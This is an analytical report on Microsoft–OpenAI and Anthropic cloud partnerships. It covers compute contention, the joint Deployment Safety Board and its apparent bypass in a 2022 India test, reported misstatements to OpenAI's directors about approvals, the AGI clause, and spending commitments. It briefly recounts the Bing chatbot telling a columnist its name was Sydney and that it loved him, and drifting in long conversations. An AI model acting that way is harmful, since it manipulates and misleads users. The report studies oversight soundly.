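Partners and labs often want the same chips. One cloud provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using too many of its scarce chips, which was driving "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. That October, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

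In-house models make chip shortages harder to manage. While OpenAI was Microsoft's main source of advanced models, giving OpenAI more chips also helped Microsoft's products. Microsoft now also needs chips to train its own MAI models. Amazon faces a similar trade-off. All its Trainium2 capacity was taken by December 2025, and it has since promised OpenAI a large amount of Trainium capacity.

Labs and partners also disagree about how much a lab must explain. In March 2025 The Information reported that Suleyman had raised his voice on a call with OpenAI's leaders in autumn 2024 because they had not given Microsoft enough documentation on o1, a model that reasons before it answers. He reportedly accused OpenAI of failing to keep its side of the deal. The New York Times had reported in October 2024 that some OpenAI employees were upset because Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI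 software without following the agreed procedure.

A contract can require a lab to share a method without specifying how well the lab must explain it. OpenAI could hand over a model's code but leave out the notes that Microsoft's researchers would need to reproduce the result. OpenAI had reason to be cautious because the person asking for the explanation was building rival models. One company that responded to the FTC described the danger of partners "cloning" a lab's research.

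Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a contract between two companies can do little to prevent it. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Salek, a Google chip veteran, for its computing team, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). Anthropic was already using Google's chips and had just confirmed that it would design its own. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former employees are not allowed to reveal trade secrets but can use their general skill and experience, and the line between the two is often unclear.

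People who worked on a joint project can also later compete with both partners. Greg Yang, a lead author of the µTransfer paper, left Microsoft in 2023 to help found Elon Musk's xAI, which develops rival models. Igor Babuschkin, one of the paper's OpenAI authors, left OpenAI for Google's DeepMind before he also helped found xAI.

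## Joint safety review before a model is released

Microsoft and OpenAI also worked together, through a joint Deployment Safety Board, to decide when a model was safe enough to release. The board appears to be the only body that has given a corporate partner a formal say over a lab's releases. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from two October 2023 documents and from reports that the companies had bypassed it.

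### How the board was meant to work

Before hosting an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) accompanied its answer, in which it wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had also agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability above which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in another product.

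For each review, the companies' teams wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. The evidence included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. The board also considered what the model could do, since developers often discover new abilities only after training. Microsoft then reviewed each of its products built on the model, because it could add filters and other protections at that stage.

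In its answer, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Under that wording, each company could stop the other from releasing such a model, which would have given Microsoft much more power than its later observer seat did. But Microsoft described the board's work only as a review, so the companies may not have agreed on how binding its decisions were.

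The board dealt only with deployment. OpenAI could decide to train a larger model, and use it internally, without asking the board.

Neither company's account of the board includes the members' names, the number from each company or an explanation of what happened when members disagreed. If each company had half the votes, a tie would presumably have blocked a release, but the companies could also have referred the decision to their chief executives. The companies did not publish the thresholds either, so outsiders cannot tell which models should have been reviewed.

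OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, announced in March 2023, was the first deployment that qualified. ChatGPT, released four months earlier on an older model, therefore seems to have fallen below the threshold. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4". If both statements are right, the board must have reviewed the other models between GPT-4's review and October 2023, but neither company listed them.

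### The test in India

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It soon alarmed people by telling New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

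In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a more serious account to the New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft's 2022 tests in India had used a version of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

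Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor to the safety board" approved it.

Microsoft reportedly changed its account after the article appeared. It acknowledged that some of the tests had included an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. The reprint includes only the denial, which may be why some later accounts treat the matter as unresolved.

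Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had said, so his account alone would be fairly weak evidence. Microsoft's reported reversal is much stronger evidence, because the company had no obvious reason to admit a breach that had not happened. The earlier statement to Semafor could also be true, since Microsoft may have started with older models in 2020 and added GPT-4 two years later.

Members of the public used the model in the Indian test before the board had considered how it might affect them. Microsoft may have thought that a small test did not count as a release, since search companies constantly try out changes on a small fraction of users. A rule that covers "deployment" needs to specify how many outside users a company can involve before it must ask for approval.

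Shaw's mention of a predecessor also makes it unclear when the board began. Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021, and OpenAI had said that the board itself reviewed GPT-4. The companies probably had some joint procedure from 2021 and gave it a more formal structure, or just a new name, during 2023.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about the board

OpenAI's directors could not easily find out what the joint safety board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises part of a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders' accounts. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India.

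Hagey also reported a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who reportedly said he had given no such advice. These episodes added to the distrust that led the directors to dismiss Altman that month.

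There were reasonable arguments for and against having the board review GPT-4 Turbo. It was a revision of a model the board had already approved, and reviewing every update would have slowed both companies down for little benefit. But GPT-4 Turbo could take in far more text at once than GPT-4, and its lower price would put it in more products. A revised model can also behave differently from the original even when its general ability is similar.

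The more serious problem was who decided whether a model crossed the threshold. If OpenAI's managers could decide this on their own, they could avoid a review by deciding that it did not, and Microsoft's members would have had to notice the omission themselves. The joint board would have been better placed to decide, even if the decision usually took only a few minutes.

### Whether the board still exists

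Neither company appears to have said publicly whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. The companies changed their contract in October 2025 and April 2026 but have not published the full agreements, so the changes do not settle the question. OpenAI warned in 2023 that the board's role might evolve.

Each company has since built a review system that does not depend on the other. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an in-house process with a similar name, "deployment safety", in which product teams consult Microsoft's own experts. These teams submitted more than 1,300 cases in 2024. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 AI features and products in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). For its most capable models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds a check for early signs of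 dangerous abilities, followed by a deeper assessment if any appear.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders accept or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI's 2023 description of the joint board covered deployments by "either party", so a sufficiently capable model from Microsoft's own MAI line would have needed the board's approval. Microsoft released seven MAI models in 2026 with no public sign that it asked for approval. It seems more likely that the board has lapsed, or has lost most of its role, than that Microsoft still lets OpenAI decide when it can release a competing model. However, the models may have fallen below the threshold, or the reviews may have stayed private.

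### Reviews without a corporate partner

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is now the clearest example of a body that can delay the company's releases. In September 2024, OpenAI said that managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had addressed its concerns. By then, it had reviewed the safety assessment of o1. The committee's members were OpenAI directors, none of them from Microsoft, and included Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

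Anthropic gives a weaker role to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must tell them in advance about actions that could significantly change it or its business, which may or may not include releasing a model. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, managers who decided to release a model that needed stronger safeguards also had to share the decision and the evidence with the directors and trustees first. The trustees could object, but the policy did not give them a veto.

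No public document appears to give Amazon or Google a part in deciding whether Claude is safe to release. They must know about most releases beforehand, since Anthropic usually offers a new Claude model through their clouds on the day it comes out, and engineers need time to prepare. One of them may also have the kind of right to advance notice or consultation that FTC staff found.

A cloud provider can, however, refuse to sell a model or limit who can buy it. In August 2025, Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 to a few selected customers instead of everyone on its cloud. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft's testers had found serious safety problems. Anyone else could still get the model from xAI, which had released it in July.

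| Review | Who decides | Power over a release | Corporate partner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, as OpenAI described it in 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI jointly | Must approve models above a threshold | Microsoft shares the decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI directors | Can delay a release | None known |
| Notice to Anthropic's trustees | Anthropic's managers | No veto for the trustees | None known |
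| Microsoft's check on Grok 4 | Microsoft | Only on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft decides as the seller |

There is no public case of the joint board delaying a model, but Microsoft's decision on Grok 4 is documented. That decision was also easier, because Microsoft had far less money at stake in xAI's model than in OpenAI's and could turn away some sales without holding up a product of its own.

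### What a second reviewer adds

Microsoft has run large software products for decades, while OpenAI knows more about how its own models behave, so each might notice a problem that the other would miss. How much a joint review helps depends on whether the two companies look at different evidence.

Suppose each company alone would catch 70 of every 100 serious problems. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 9 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But the joint board relied on documents that the companies' own teams had prepared. If 15 of the 100 problems never appeared in those documents and each company caught 70 of the other 85, both would miss about 3 of those 85. The board would then miss nearly 18 problems in total, twice as many. These figures are invented, but they show why a second reviewer should run some tests of its own.

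A reviewer also has to be willing to act on what it finds. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's models and wanted to use GPT-4 in Bing to win users from Google. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's money and computing power. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Their interests sometimes differed. Microsoft had been using GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks when OpenAI announced the model (Search Engine Roundtable, *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks*, 2023). Before the Bing launch, OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model (Business Standard, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal). It is easier for a company to be careful when it isn't about to launch a product. Microsoft went ahead,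 by Shaw's account with the joint body's approval.

The companies had tested GPT-4 together, and Microsoft had tested the Bing chatbot in many more rounds before its limited release, but this testing did not prevent the conversations that alarmed people. Microsoft's remedies included limiting the number of replies in each session, because the chatbot tended to drift in long conversations. The episode is only modest evidence that the review was poor, since no test finds everything and only a limited group of people could use the preview.

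### What would make a joint board effective

A joint board needs a binding veto that applies before any member of the public uses the model. The India test shows that a right of review has little effect if one partner can start without it. The contract could penalise a partner that ignores the veto, for example by suspending its licence to use a model that it deployed without approval.

Giving the veto to the partner creates a different problem now that Microsoft builds rival models. Microsoft could delay an OpenAI release on safety grounds and gain time for its own product, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the objection was sincere. Microsoft would also learn from the review documents what OpenAI's next model could do. OpenAI would have the same incentive to delay Microsoft's models when it reviewed them. Competition authorities would have good reason to look closely at two rivals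 who could control each other's launch dates.

Independent members would help address both the partners' shared interest in releasing models and their rivalry. They should own no shares in either company and have enough votes to settle disagreements between the partners or stop a release that both want. They could also read one partner's most sensitive test results and give the other only a summary. Because the companies would still choose and pay these members, it would be important to give them fixed terms and bar either company from dismissing them over a decision it disliked.

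The board should also publish a record of its decisions. A short entry for each model could give the date of the review, the outcome and any conditions, without revealing how the lab trained the model. Such a record would have quickly settled the India dispute. Without one, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* could only report Kokotajlo's complaint and Microsoft's denial. It suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the critics offered so few details.

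Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about all voluntary safety commitments. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them, and that an employee who sees a breach may have nobody to tell except the company itself. A joint board could at least have given such an employee a second company to tell, but in the Indian case the second company was running the test.

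## Exclusivity, technology licences and the AGI clause

The main contract between Microsoft and OpenAI covered much more than the Deployment Safety Board, which dealt only with the release of models. At different times, the contract limited where OpenAI could buy computing, who could sell its models and which research methods it could keep to itself. Microsoft could enforce these limits without a vote or board seat, because it could sue if OpenAI broke them. The companies have loosened most of the limits since October 2025.

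### How a contract narrows a lab's choices

Exclusive supply is the most restrictive of these terms because the lab can buy computing from only one company, so it cannot grow faster than that company builds data centres. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and OpenAI had to move its existing systems to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. FTC staff found a note in OpenAI's public code suggesting that the move was still under way in December 2020, 17 months after the partnership began. In January 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.

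A right of first refusal is milder than exclusivity. Suppose Oracle offers to build OpenAI a data centre for $10 billion. OpenAI has to take the offer to Microsoft, which can win the contract by matching it. OpenAI gets its computing either way, but Oracle may not bid next time, and Microsoft learns what a competitor charges. Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal over new computing in January 2025, when OpenAI joined Stargate. It gave up that right in October 2025.

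Other terms control sales. A first-release term gives the partner's cloud each new product before any other cloud, while a parity term requires the lab to treat the partner as well as it treats its other sales channels. One cloud provider said internally that it had sought parity on release dates, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing. In at least one of the partnerships that FTC staff studied, the lab effectively could not release a model through its own API until the partner's cloud had it too. Under such a term, engineering delays at the partner can delay the public's access to a model.

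A technology licence gives a partner the right to use a lab's models, code or research methods. With a licence to the models, the partner can run them, sell them and build them into its own products. If it also has a licence to the research methods, it can learn to make such models itself. An exclusive licence stops the lab from giving the same rights to anyone else.

Licences also affect each side's bargaining power, because they determine what the partner would keep if the relationship ended. A lab that threatens to leave has less leverage over a partner that can continue without it. In November 2023 Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft had the people, computing and data to do so.

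Exclusivity can also affect other companies. FTC staff noted that a cloud provider shut out of a large lab's business might find it harder to expand, which could leave other labs with fewer places to buy computing. They did not try to establish whether this had happened.

### Three versions of the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

The table compares the original terms with those OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft published a nearly identical version of the April announcement. Both OpenAI announcements are short summaries, and the first column relies partly on press reports.

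| Term | 2019–2023 | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Microsoft is the "primary cloud partner" |
| Selling OpenAI's products | Through OpenAI and Microsoft, all running on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but first on Azure |
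| Licence to models and products | Only technology that falls short of AGI | Through 2032, including AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Licence to research methods | Access to some methods; full terms not public | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if sooner | OpenAI winds down transfers |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Continue until a panel verifies AGI, but spread over a longer period | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
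| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | No change announced | None |
| OpenAI's cloud purchases | Billions of dollars | A further $250bn | No change announced |
| OpenAI's work with others | Restricted | Can develop some products with other companies | No remaining limit announced, apart from first release on Azure |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with others | No new limit announced |

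In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give each other more freedom. Microsoft could now pursue AGI, which The Decoder called perhaps the biggest change for the company. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models below certain computing thresholds. OpenAI described those thresholds as far above the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have limited Microsoft for some time.

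OpenAI gained permission to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as long as they met certain capability criteria. It could also sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Apparently OpenAI had previously needed Microsoft's agreement to release some of its models openly.

The new limits were still awkward to apply. When it announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. This applied even to requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Where an OpenAI service could run therefore depended partly on whether it remembered earlier requests, which has little to do with what most customers want from it.

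The companies dropped this distinction two months later, and OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had written in a leaked memo that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. A business that bought all its computing from Amazon, for example, would have needed a second supplier to use OpenAI's API. The change also removed an obstacle to OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, over which Microsoft had considered suing.

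Microsoft still gets OpenAI's products first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The announcement applies this exception only to which cloud gets a product first, although Windows Central reads it as a condition on OpenAI's working with other clouds at all. Taken literally, the "and" means that OpenAI can release a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft is unable to support it and also chooses not to. The announcement does not specify the length of Azure's head start. A lead of a few months could determine which cloud a customer chooses, but a few hours would have almost no effect on OpenAI.

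### Who gains from each sale

The April agreement changed the companies' incentives as well as their rights. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times, reports that before the change, Microsoft received 20% of what customers spent with OpenAI, and OpenAI received 20% of what customers spent on its models through Microsoft.

Microsoft still gets its $20 when OpenAI makes the sale, including on rival clouds, but OpenAI no longer gets anything when Microsoft makes the sale. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to draw customers away from Microsoft's service. Azure's right to offer OpenAI's products first gives Microsoft some protection.

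HotHardware puts the total cap on OpenAI's payments at $38 billion and estimates that it will save OpenAI $97 billion. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue, if the count starts with the new agreement. The estimated saving assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $135 billion, which implies total revenue of $675 billion by the end of 2030.

That would require very fast growth. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, of which Microsoft would receive $7.2 billion. But if revenue grows at anywhere near the assumed rate, the payments will stop well before 2030. Microsoft will then profit from OpenAI's sales only through its shares and its cloud business.

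The Irish Times cites a person who thought the cap was probably annual, but OpenAI's phrase "total cap" fits HotHardware's figure better. The newspaper also reports that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, whereas the companies' announcement mentions only a licence "through 2032".

### How the contracts defined AGI

From 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had developed AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*). The definition came from OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles it published in 2018.

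This definition sets a high bar but is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system that did all office work better than people but could not do physical work might meet one of these tests and fail another. It is also unclear whether a system counts as "highly autonomous" if it could work without people but a company keeps them in charge of it, as some companies may.

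OpenAI left the decision on whether it had reached AGI to its nonprofit's board, which had six members in 2023. OpenAI stated on its website that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (VentureBeat, 2023). According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, on the basis of one very good model.

But the board may have had less discretion than the website suggested. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through OpenAI's public statements and a December 2024 report by The Information. According to that report, an undisclosed 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's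 share of those profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.

The profit test suited an investor like Microsoft. A declaration of AGI would be much less of a financial threat if Microsoft lost its rights only when OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed. But the test had little to do with the charter's definition of AGI. A profitable advertising business built on a fairly ordinary chatbot might pass it, and a system that could do almost any job might fail if it cost too much to run.

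It is unclear how the two tests fitted together. The board may have kept the right to decide but had to use the $100 billion test as its standard. If so, OpenAI's public account left out the most important part. Readers would have thought that a charity's directors would judge what the technology could do, when the contract required them to judge how much money it could make.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. This protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but nothing in the announcement let Microsoft or the panel start the process, so OpenAI could have built AGI without declaring it.

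The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would resolve disagreements. The Decoder criticised the lack of public criteria and noted that the companies with the most money at stake were setting up the process. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said it was also unclear which definition the panel would use. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and process had not changed, but they do not appear to have announced a panel.

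Microsoft and OpenAI ended the arrangement that April. Their announcement does not mention AGI, but it makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes from this that the clause no longer applies. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft secured the clause's removal in exchange for giving up exclusivity.

### A declaration of AGI under each agreement

Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and its board declares that the model is AGI.

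Under the terms OpenAI described in 2023, Microsoft would have had no right to the new model. Its Copilot assistant could have kept using older OpenAI models, because the licence covered pre-AGI technology. Some accounts, including Transformer's, say more broadly that a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access, but OpenAI's description excludes only the AGI itself. The loss would still have been severe, because Microsoft would have been selling ageing models while OpenAI sold a much better one. If the contract contained the reported profit test, Microsoft could have disputed the declaration, and a court might have had to decide whether the model could earn $100 billion.

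If the board had made the same declaration in January 2026, Microsoft's rights would have changed only once the panel confirmed it. Microsoft would then have lost its licence to OpenAI's research methods, the exclusivity of its other rights and its claim to a share of future revenue, though it might still have received some delayed payments. It could still have used the new model through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The decision would not have affected its shares, and nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI could have cancelled its $250 billion of cloud purchases.

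OpenAI would therefore still have had a large financial reason to declare AGI in early 2026. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's expected revenue for the year was about $7 billion. Microsoft had less reason to fear a declaration than before, because it needed the technology for its products more than it needed the payments.

If OpenAI's board declared today that the company had achieved AGI, the declaration would have no known effect on its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until the end of 2030 or until it reached the cap. The declaration might affect OpenAI's share price or prompt regulators to intervene.

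### Microsoft's view into OpenAI's research

In April 2026, Microsoft also accepted reduced access to OpenAI's research. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a "wind-down process" and would stop transferring its most advanced research, "other than what is necessary for Microsoft to commercialise". The companies' announcement does not mention the wind-down, but it describes Microsoft's licence as covering only "models and products".

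The wind-down probably takes away the research rights defined in the October 2025 agreement. These rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, as well as models built only for research or internal use. As *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out at the time, Microsoft could therefore get access to models that OpenAI never meant to release. It could also legally use what it learned to build its own AGI. Without the wind-down, these rights could have lasted until the end of 2030, more than four and a half years longer.

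The 2025 agreement put several other things outside the research category, including a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. It needs most of them to sell OpenAI's models on Azure, so they probably still count as "necessary". It could sell the models without knowing OpenAI's choice of training data or seeing its records of failed experiments and its plans for the next model.

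The two companies could easily disagree about material that falls between these. Microsoft's engineers might say they need to know how OpenAI trained a model to use other software, because customers will ask them why it sometimes fails. OpenAI might answer that a user manual is enough. Under the new terms, OpenAI could refuse a request like Suleyman's for more documentation on o1 unless Microsoft showed that it needed the material to sell the product.

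Microsoft can still learn a lot from the models themselves, because having the weights lets its researchers run any test they like and study a model's design in detail. In October 2026, six months after the wind-down began, Suleyman still used technical information about OpenAI's models to compare MAI-Base-2 with one of them. Either the wind-down was not yet complete, or Microsoft had got the information another way that the new terms allowed.

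OpenAI also cannot take back the methods that Microsoft's researchers learned before April 2026. These will remain useful for a while, but AI research moves fast enough that their value will fall each year. Nadella has claimed that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. It could probably still sell the current models, but it is less likely to be able to develop the next ones from OpenAI's work, which helps explain why it is investing so heavily in its own.

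### Whether the clause protected OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's founders wanted AGI to benefit everyone, but they needed a large company's money to build it. The AGI clause was meant to reconcile these by letting Microsoft profit from everything OpenAI made before AGI, while the nonprofit kept control of AGI itself. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the clause's purpose was to prevent the commercial use of AGI. Willison quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who imagined the clause working perfectly, with the board handing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying goodbye and going back to helping humanity.

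The clause was more dependable than appeals to a partner's good intentions because Microsoft could not remove it without OpenAI's consent. It also gave OpenAI something to trade. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and said that the company no longer had to fear OpenAI "triggering the AGI clause". If Microsoft had not been worried about losing access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI might have had to give up much more for the freedom to sell on other clouds.

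But the clause was badly designed as protection for the mission, because it kept AGI from Microsoft without stopping OpenAI from selling AGI itself. This gap mattered less in 2019, when OpenAI's leaders did not expect to run a product business. Sam Altman later said of the company's need for products and large investments, "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure."

The clause would also have taken effect too late to prevent many kinds of harm. A model could help criminals break into computer systems long before it outperformed people at most work, and Microsoft would have had full rights to it. Tying access to particular dangers and safeguards would have protected the public better than relying on a single, distant threshold.

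The AGI clause's worst effect was to give the people who had to judge whether AGI had arrived a stake in the answer. OpenAI stood to gain from saying yes and Microsoft from saying no, so neither could be trusted to answer honestly. OpenAI also had reason to hold back, because a declaration would have started a dispute with Microsoft while OpenAI depended on it for almost all its computing. An independent panel could have reduced this problem, but the companies would have had to publish a definition of AGI and choose members neither of them could influence.

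The clause therefore helped OpenAI negotiate more than it protected the public, and removing it was reasonable. But the companies have not announced a replacement. The 2025 terms at least required "appropriate safety guardrails" before Microsoft could use AGI, and the April announcement does not mention them. OpenAI's only reliable way to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft may now be to use it internally and never turn it into a product. The wind-down makes this easier than it was in 2025, when Microsoft also had rights to internal models.

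### Anthropic's several clouds

Anthropic has never had a single exclusive cloud provider, as OpenAI did, and Amazon clearly has no right to be its only supplier. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend at least an average of $11 billion a year with Amazon. Within months it had also made agreements with SpaceXAI that will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

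Anthropic was in a better position than OpenAI to resist exclusivity. OpenAI signed its first agreement in 2019, when it had no important product and few companies would have invested $1 billion in it. Anthropic raised large sums from both Amazon and Google in 2023, and each had a reason to keep the other from becoming its exclusive partner. Amazon got a lesser status than exclusive provider. FTC staff found that one partnership entitled the cloud provider to call itself the lab's "primary" provider, and cited Amazon's 2023 announcement with Anthropic as an example.

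Anthropic accepted restrictions even though it dealt with several cloud providers. FTC staff found that "multiple partnerships" limited how labs could work with other cloud providers or share benefits with them. Two of the three partnerships studied were Anthropic's, so at least one must have contained such a term in 2024. The same reasoning applies to access to models, methods and code, which several partnerships gave cloud providers. Anthropic has since signed new agreements with both Amazon and Google, so these terms may have changed.

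Parity would be the easiest restriction for Anthropic to accept. It can promise Amazon, Google and Microsoft that each will get a new Claude model as soon as the others do, and keep that promise by releasing everywhere on the same day, whereas it could promise first access to only one of them. The drawback is that the slowest cloud might delay the others, unless the contracts let Anthropic release without a partner that isn't ready.

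OpenAI's position has become much more like Anthropic's since April 2026, but Microsoft kept two advantages that none of Anthropic's partners is publicly known to have. Microsoft gets OpenAI's products before any other cloud provider, and it can use OpenAI's models in its own products through 2032 without paying royalties.

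## Dependence on a partner's computing, money and customers

A lab can be free to use any cloud provider and still depend heavily on a few of them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion. The same three companies bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. A supplier in this position can influence a lab without having a vote, by being slow to provide more chips, raising its prices when a contract ends or holding back its next investment.

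### How the money goes round

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Amazon paid $5 billion soon afterwards and left the rest for later. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's chips and cloud services.

Anthropic can use the $5 billion from Amazon to pay Amazon for computing, and Amazon counts those payments as revenue when it delivers the computing. The extra computing lets Anthropic serve more customers, which makes it more attractive to other investors. When they invest at a higher price, Amazon records a gain on its stake. Fortune reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $74.2 billion at the end of March, when investors in the latest funding round had valued the whole company at $380 billion. Two months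 later, new investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

FTC staff called this pattern "circular spending". They wrote that the cloud provider is largely investing by supplying computing, and that this may be a way to limit its potential losses. The table compares investments with the purchases that labs promised in return. The 2026 investment figures include money partners have promised but not yet paid.

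| Partnership | Partner's investment | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Purchases per $1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 | $4bn | $4bn over five years | $1.00 |
| Google, by 2024 | $2.55bn | At least $3bn | About $1.20 |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Up to $5bn | $30bn | $6.00 |
| Amazon, late 2026 | Up to $33bn | $110bn | About $3.30 |
| Google, late 2026 | Up to about $43bn | $121.3bn | About $2.80 |

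The Microsoft figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*.

In 2023 Amazon could expect to get its whole investment back as cloud revenue, though not as profit, because it had to buy the chips and run the data centres. By late 2026 its investment covered less than a third of what Anthropic had promised to buy, and Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. The common complaint that partners simply lend labs the money to buy their products was fair for the 2023 deal but fits the present one less well.

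### What Anthropic has promised to buy

A spending commitment is a lab's promise to buy a minimum amount of a provider's services, whether or not it uses them. Anthropic's commitments grew while it was preparing to list its shares, so press reports give several figures for the same contract. The September column below comes from a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The November column comes from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

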